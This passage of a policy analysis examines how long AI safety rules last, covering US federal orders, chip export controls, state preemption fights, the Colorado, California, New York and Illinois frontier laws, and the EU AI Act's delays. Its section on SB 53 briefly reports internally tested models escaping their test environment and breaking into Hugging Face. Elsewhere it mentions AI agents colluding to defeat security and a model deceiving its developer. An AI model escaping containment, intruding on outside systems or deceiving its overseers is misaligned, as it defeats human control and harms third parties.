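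The institute had never set binding standards, so Lutnick had little to lift, and the testing continued. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do (NIST, 2026).

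CAISI is narrower than its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, because it concentrates on national security. Like the institute, it can't compel a company to hand over a model. But a study that coded the institute as abolished in June 2025 would leave out most of the testing that the US government has done.

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI. It required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI systems. If a system could affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to test it, monitor it and assess its impact by December 2024, or stop using it. Trump's January 2025 order gave the budget office 60 days to revise the memorandum, and the office issued a replacement that April.

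The replacement kept the chief AI officers, the lists, and the requirements for testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI classed as "high-impact". It diluted the rules by dropping several protections, such as the duties to look for unfair effects on particular groups and to let people opt out where practicable. It also delayed the rules by giving agencies another year to comply.

Trump first ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. He told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. Biden's Executive Order 14110 also called for the companies to report foreign customers who used those servers to train large AI models. The department proposed a regulation covering both requirements in January 2024 but had not finalized it a year later. Revoking Biden's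 order removed the basis for the AI reports but left Trump's 2021 order in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since, so the checks are better described as never adopted than as reversed.

The surviving parts had some support besides the order. CAISI depends on NIST's general powers and the companies' consent. A 2020 statute requires the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and a 2022 statute requires the lists of systems. By contrast, the Defense Production Act allowed a president to demand reports on training runs but did not require it.

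### Controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are mainly meant to slow China's military and its AI industry, but they are also relevant to safety because they affect who can train the most powerful models. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It tightened the restrictions a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below those limits.

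In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department issued a much broader rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. All other countries, including India and the Gulf states, faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The rule also imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most capable closed AI models.

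Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The rule had formally been in place for four months, but its main requirements never took effect.

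The controls on China have changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its presumption of refusing licences for such chips. It now judges applications case by case and attaches conditions.

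The 2023 limits still require licences, but the government has become more willing to grant them. This change may matter more to China's AI companies than the withdrawal of the January 2025 rule, which never applied in practice.

Some members of Congress want to take part of this decision away from the president. In July 2026 they added the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia and AMD have lobbied the administration to remove or soften the act, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee.

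### The testing order of June 2026

For most of 2025, the second Trump administration's AI policy was to remove obstacles for developers. By spring 2026, it was considering more oversight, largely because AI models were getting better at hacking into computer systems. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The draft order of May 2026 was much weaker. It asked developers to let the government review their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

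The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but cancelled it that morning. *Three Calls* attributes the cancellation to interventions by Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser. OpenAI had supported the order. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of the country's lead over China, according to Fortune.

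Trump signed a revised version of the order without a ceremony on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled event, although the newsletter described the order as shelved with no replacement announced. Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) that the main concession was to cut the review period from 90 days to about a month. Studies of signed orders would miss this change because the order was weakened before it was signed.

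The text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for what the order calls a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
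3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Under the order, every step that involves a developer is voluntary. Its binding instructions apply to agencies, which had 30 days to begin strengthening federal computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the approach as keeping a permissive environment for AI development in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

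Agencies had 60 days to design the testing framework. They finalised it in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without a public text, outsiders have no standard for checking whether companies are taking part as intended.

The June 2026 order restored only some of what the 2025 revocation had removed. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on their training and their own safety tests, which covered biological as well as cyber risks. The 2026 order lets the government test models itself, which provides better evidence than a company's report, but only for hacking abilities and only if the company agrees. CAISI's agreements, which are also voluntary, fill part of the gap. The government probably knows more about the leading models than it did in 2024, but it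 has less power to require companies to share information.

The voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for the companies to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and after release, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term does not change any company's duties, but anyone searching for later federal AI rules will need to use both terms.

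### Attempts to override state AI laws

As federal duties shrank, state laws became more important, and so did efforts to preempt them. The first serious attempt in Congress was in the 2025 tax and spending bill. The version the House passed on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and it contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

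Republicans were passing the bill through a special budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but limits what a bill can contain. In the Senate, they therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get a share of a new broadband fund. Governors and state legislators of both parties objected. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety, but Blackburn withdrew her support within a day or so. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

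That vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because even Cruz, the measure's main sponsor, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Republican leaders tried again later that year to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December without a vote.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a litigation team solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considers "onerous" can also lose part of their federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and financial pressure.

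The order has had modest effects so far. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The litigation may have contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the law once, months before the order. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

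More recent proposals in Congress would offer something in return for preempting state laws. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

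Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, set conditions on their own purchases and regulate businesses that use AI. On 19 November, Trahan proposed what she called "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force.

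Whether preemption counts as a reversal depends partly on what replaces the state rules. The 2025 proposal would have suspended them without replacing them. A federal floor might formally end some state laws but increase developers' duties in most of the country. The three-year draft falls between the two, because its audits would be stricter than most state requirements but states could no longer add to them.

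Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers after that. A broad ban on state AI laws without federal safety rules therefore now looks unlikely before 2029. A federal standard is more plausible, but Trump could veto one he considered too strict.

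### How long the federal measures have lasted

The table covers six federal measures that restrained or tested AI after October 2023. It lists the parts of Executive Order 14110 separately and omits the order itself, to avoid counting the same event twice. It also leaves out voluntary pledges by companies, the cloud identity checks, which never took effect, and the December 2025 order, which aims to remove rules. The last two columns run to 5 December 2026 for measures still intact or in force.

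| Measure | Began | Fate | Years before it ended or was loosened | Years in force in some form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | January 2024 | Ended January 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Testing by the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | November 2023 | Renamed June 2025; testing continues | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | March 2024 | Replaced by looser rules April 2025 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
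| Limits on chip sales to China, as tightened in 2023 | November 2023 | Loosened January 2026 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Worldwide chip export rule | January 2025 | Abandoned May 2025 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Voluntary testing order | June 2026 | In force | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **8.1** | **10.7** |

Two of the six measures ended outright in 10.7 years of combined exposure, a hazard of 19% a year (95% range: 2% to 68%). If loosening also counts as failure, four failed in 8.1 years of combined exposure, or 49% a year. Counting the AI Safety Institute's change of name and mission as a fifth failure would raise the rate to about 76%.

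These rates are high, but most of the failures came from a single event, Trump's return to office. Three of the four occurred within four months of it. The five measures that existed under Biden were in force for a combined four years during his term, and he loosened none of them. The 49% rate is therefore too high for an ordinary year and probably too low for a year in which a president hostile to the measures takes office.

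## What has happened to AI laws in US states and the European Union?

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before any of its duties took effect. The European Union has postponed the largest part of its AI Act by 12 to 16 months, but has also added two bans. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. None of the three has been repealed, but New York weakened its law about three months after the governor signed it.

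These are a few prominent laws among many. By July 2026, US states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. Its main aim was to stop those systems from discriminating, and it required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent this. It also required the businesses to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. These duties were due to start on 1 February 2026.

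Industry disliked the law, and Polis himself had reservations (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. On 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026) but did not settle whether the law was valid.

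Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, when the first law had been on the books for two years but had not yet taken effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

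The table compares the main duties in the two laws. "Users" are the businesses that use AI to make decisions about people.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and users | None |
| Risk-management programme | Users | None |
| Impact assessment | Users, every year | None |
| Public statement about the systems | Developers and users | None |
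| Documentation from developers to users | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people that AI is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Chance to correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Time to fix a breach before the state sues | Not guaranteed | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

Colorado kept most of the rights that its 2024 law gave people after a bad decision, but dropped the duties meant to prevent bad decisions. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as others. The 2024 law would have required the landlord to check for this in the yearly assessment. Under the new law, each rejected applicant gets an explanation and can ask for a human to review the decision, but nobody has to compare the groups, and an applicant who sees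 only their own rejection is unlikely to notice the pattern.

Applicants can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws. Under *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), using AI is no defence in such a case. The bill divides fault between the developer and the user, and generally voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability for discrimination. This may partly explain why the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified for the bill at a hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

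Colorado's new law may be hard to enforce. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature gave that office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job. The law covers decisions by employers, lenders, landlords and colleges across the state, although it exempts much of health care. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how often it gave companies time to fix a breach. New York City never had to publish such figures for its hiring law, so non-enforcement should be easier for researchers to detect in Colorado.

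Democrats held Colorado's governorship and both legislative chambers throughout the reversal, and Robert Rodriguez, a main sponsor of the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. The federal lawsuit probably affected the timing of the replacement, since the new bill appeared within days of the court's order, but it cannot explain the first postponement.

### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

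California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI failed in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom then convened a group of AI researchers, whose report shaped a milder bill, SB 53. He signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

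SB 53 applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. They must:

- publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model
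- tell the state about critical safety incidents
- protect employees who warn of serious dangers

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also directs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. An earlier version, for example, would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. As with the 2026 federal testing order, the cuts came too early to count as a reversal.

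New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost more of its original provisions. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended law drops that ban. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it adds oversight by the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

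The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that New York's law still has higher fines for repeat violations than California's but has no whistleblower protections. The duties begin in January 2027.

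New York's governor signed a strong statute and the legislature later weakened it, but she had made the changes a condition of signing. It is therefore debatable whether the state diluted a law or finished negotiating one. The case should count in an estimate of how much of a newly signed law will survive, but not in an estimate of how often settled laws weaken.

Illinois then added the kind of audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and update it yearly, report on new models before deploying them, and have an independent auditor examine their safety practices every year (Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). No other US jurisdiction required such audits when Pritzker signed the law, according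 to GW Regulatory Studies Center, which says the three state laws appear to be coordinated. Pritzker presented his as part of a state-led push for a national framework (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*).

Because the laws are similar, a company that already complies with California's has less to gain from fighting New York's. But the similarity also means that one federal statute, or one court decision about what states may require, could make all three unenforceable.

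### Stable laws, changeable contents

All three laws depend heavily on documents that the companies write themselves. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Relying on company documents should also make the laws last longer. Legislators do not need to amend SB 53 each time a test becomes obsolete, because a developer can put a better one in its own framework.

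A developer can also use this flexibility to lower its standards. AI companies have repeatedly loosened their safety frameworks, and SB 53 lets them do so if they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The law also forbids false statements about following the framework, so a published promise is more binding than a voluntary one while it remains in the framework. If a developer replaced a promise to stop training with a promise to write a report, researchers would record no change in the statute.

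The laws also allow federal rules to take over without a repeal. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency can designate a federal standard at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead. This option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but Illinois also applies it to safety frameworks and audits. The law firm thinks the clauses make courts less likely to find the state laws implicitly preempted. The clauses offer no protection if Congress expressly preempts the laws.

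### The first incidents fell outside California's law

SB 53 faced an early test in July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. OpenAI itself had revealed the break-in.

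This was a gap in the law's coverage rather than a failure to enforce it, since officials could hardly punish a company for not making a report that the law did not require. Still, anyone who read SB 53 in June would have expected it to lead to more disclosure than it did in July.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A regulator could receive a prompt report and still be unable to work out why a model misbehaved.

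California does not appear to have announced any fine under SB 53 by early December 2026. The law had applied for only eleven months, so the apparent lack of fines is weak evidence of how officials will enforce it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats many basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The answers could make SB 53 considerably stricter or looser without a vote in the legislature.

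### Pressure to strengthen the rules

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

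The request was fairly narrow. OpenAI proposed to define the new incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not a model that deceived its own developer without harming an outsider. OpenAI also had its own reasons to ask, since it had just suffered an embarrassing incident and a legal duty would make its rivals pay for monitoring that it was already adding. Even so, a company that wants a law extended is unlikely to spend money trying to repeal it, at least for now.

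Legislators had only ten days left in their session and do not appear to have amended SB 53, but they passed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a process for approving independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and bars unregistered ones from auditing AI. The bills set up some of the systems that an audit requirement like the one in Illinois would need, but neither imposes such a requirement.

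Newsom went further on 18 September by issuing *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). Its preamble cites attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. The order requires state agencies to develop safety recommendations, some of which were part of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The best known is a "kill switch" for shutting down a model.

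CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order asks experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits. It does not require developers to build a shutoff. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can ignore the recommendations or revoke the order. The order is therefore better evidence of a change in political mood than of a durable new rule. Still, the vetoed ideas returned within two years, much as many narrowly defeated ballot measures pass at a later attempt.

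### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or control medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most capable models must test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents.

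The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. As the largest stage approached, many of the technical standards that companies needed were unfinished. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EU governments gave the AI part its final approval on 29 June 2026. It took effect at what Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) calls "the very last minute", on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

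The table shows the original and new timetables. Details of the changes come mainly from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the start date of the new bans comes from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Part of the Act | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
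| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | February 2025 | In force, but softened |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of these models | August 2026 | Unchanged, with wider supervision |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
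| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on AI for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images | None | December 2026 |

Some of the changes also narrow the high-risk rules permanently. An AI system that only assists a user or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. The full high-risk rules no longer cover machinery directly, which will need separate legislation. The Commission can also limit how the Act applies where another EU product law has equivalent requirements for AI. Some of the relief that the Act gave small companies now extends to slightly larger ones.

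The amendments rolled back almost nothing already in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information website, says they rolled back nothing, but they did loosen the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures that support this. The change is small, but a company with untrained staff, which could have failed the old duty, can now point to the courses it offered.

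The EU's delay is easier to justify than most, because companies could hardly show that they met unfinished technical standards. White & Case says the extra time does not materially reduce the work required. But a postponement also gives opponents longer to seek further cuts, as happened in Colorado, where legislators postponed the first law and then repealed it nine months later. The EU's new dates are fixed, so another delay would need another amendment, but the earlier date of August 2026 was also fixed and was still postponed.

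The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the American frontier laws. It also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those models. The office now also supervises certain AI systems that developers build on their own models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

Enforcement has barely begun. National authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking the bans since August 2025, but many governments were late in appointing those authorities. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for most breaches is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have announced a fine under the Act. The largest fines under the EU's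 privacy law came years after it took effect, so a lack of fines in the Commission's first four months would not be surprising.

### Counting the changes

The next table covers the six statutes described here. It leaves out narrower laws on topics such as chatbots and deepfakes, and California's laws on auditors. Each amending law counts at most once in each column. The years run from enactment to repeal or to 5 December 2026, and the total comes from unrounded figures.

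| Law | Enacted | Years | Repeals | Dilutions | Delays | Strengthenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | May 2026 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
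| **Total** | | **7.6** | **1** | **2** | **2** | **1** |

One repeal in 7.6 law-years is a rate of 13% a year (95% range: 0.3% to 73%). If delays and dilutions also count as failures, three of the six laws failed in 5.8 law-years, a rate of 51% a year. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as 11% a year, or high enough that 95% of new laws would be repealed, delayed or diluted within two years.

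The labels leave out some important differences. Colorado replaced its repealed law with one that kept about half of the duties, so recording the change as a repeal exaggerates the loss. In September 2026, California repealed its law on designing online services for children and replaced it with a similar but stricter one, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The AI Act was strengthened only once, but that change added two new bans and gave the AI Office wider powers, which a tally of one against two does not show.

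The six laws are also among the most prominent, and prominent laws attract the most opposition. The other state AI laws may well have been more stable, since few companies would pay lobbyists to fight measures such as a ban on deepfakes in election advertisements.

Almost all the weakening happened before the duties took effect. The high-risk rules, Colorado's first law and New York's original fines never bound a company. Duties that did take effect have been weakened less often. The AI Act's original bans, its literacy duty, its rules for general-purpose models and most of its transparency rules, together with SB 53, have been in operation for about six years combined. Legislators have softened only the literacy duty in that time, a rate of about 17% a year. The rules are probably less durable than this rate suggests, because legislators postponed the duties that companies found hardest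 to meet, and nobody yet knows whether legislators will weaken those once they apply.

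## Which features make a rule last, and do AI rules have them?

Rules tend to last when an organised group benefits from them, when companies have already paid to comply, and when the rules' wording keeps up with the technology. Most AI safety rules are weak on all three counts. Their benefits are spread thinly across many people, complying has required little investment so far, and several apply only above a fixed amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Public hostility to the AI industry and a series of incidents have given these rules some protection, but that protection may not last.

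### Groups that defend a rule

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics, and Medicare is a standard example. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect their new health benefits, and they call the programme a tremendous political success.

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows major US reforms after they passed and argues that those that last break up the old alliance of agencies and interest groups. After Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, it closed the board that had set them, and airlines rebuilt their routes for a competitive market. Restoring the old controls would have required a new agency and hurt companies that had adapted. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks but left lobbyists and congressional committees free to restore them, which they gradually did.

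Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people defend benefits more readily when they can see them. Pensioners notice their Social Security payments, but it is much harder to build a coalition around a health regulation that slightly reduces the spread of disease. AI safety rules have the same problem, because people saved from a cyberattack by a safety test will never know it.

A few AI rules may still create defenders. Illinois now requires yearly audits, so auditing firms will earn money that depends on the law. The law is only five months old, so it is conjecture whether these firms will become an effective lobby. The evidence is slightly better for government testing bodies. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, December 2024) argued that AI safety institutes attract less organised opposition than binding rules and can build credibility before the next chance to legislate.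 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 seven weeks later, but the US institute continued testing under a new name.

Rules also tend to last longer when both parties support them. Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party, whatever the total number of votes. Colorado's 2026 AI law had support from both parties, passing the state Senate 34 to 1.

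### Who pays and who benefits

Patashnik and Kent Weaver think a policy is likely to run into trouble if it spreads its benefits thinly while imposing large, immediate losses on a particular group. Safety rules often fit this description. Ragusa notes that the recipients of a benefit programme will fight its repeal, but when a safety rule ends, the regulated companies save money at once and the public takes on a small extra risk that few people notice.

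Leicht adds that rules against future dangers impose costs years before anyone sees a benefit. He also observed that many opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions, and he expected them to organise faster next time.

The AI industry has since organised on a large scale. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) funded by technology executives and investors, had raised over $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that month that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups. Anthropic had given $20 million to one of the pro-safety groups, Public First, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million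 to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The theory of concentrated costs does not predict that a regulated company will pay for a campaign for regulation. Anthropic's funding also leaves that campaign dependent on one company's willingness to support it.

It is hard to tell what effect the money had. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, but such groups often choose likely winners. The group also opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a primary for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, but Democrats did well nationally, so many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives better evidence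 of public feeling. It reported before the vote that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

### Money already spent

Companies that fight a rule before it takes effect may defend it once they have paid to comply. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants, at a projected cost of $9.6 billion a year. Utilities sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate (E&E News, *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*). By then many plants had already installed the equipment, and nearly all the others installed it within a year.

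When the Trump administration reconsidered the rule in 2018, the industry asked it to leave the limits alone. Clean Energy Group (2018) and six other industry bodies and unions wrote that plant owners had spent more than $18 billion and that plants already decommissioned could not reopen. State regulators were also still deciding how much of the cost utilities could pass on to customers. If the rule disappeared, a regulator might ask why customers should pay for equipment that no law required.

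The EPA went ahead anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the agency was rushing to finish the rollback even though one utility, American Electric Power, had spent more than $1 billion on this and related rules. That year the EPA withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but left the limits in force. The industry's support probably helped to save the limits, but it didn't protect their legal basis.

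AI developers would lose much less from a repeal. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as "very light-touch". It mainly requires documents and reports, and several of the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before it passed, so repealing it would waste little equipment. The low costs protect the law in a different way, by giving companies less reason to attack it.

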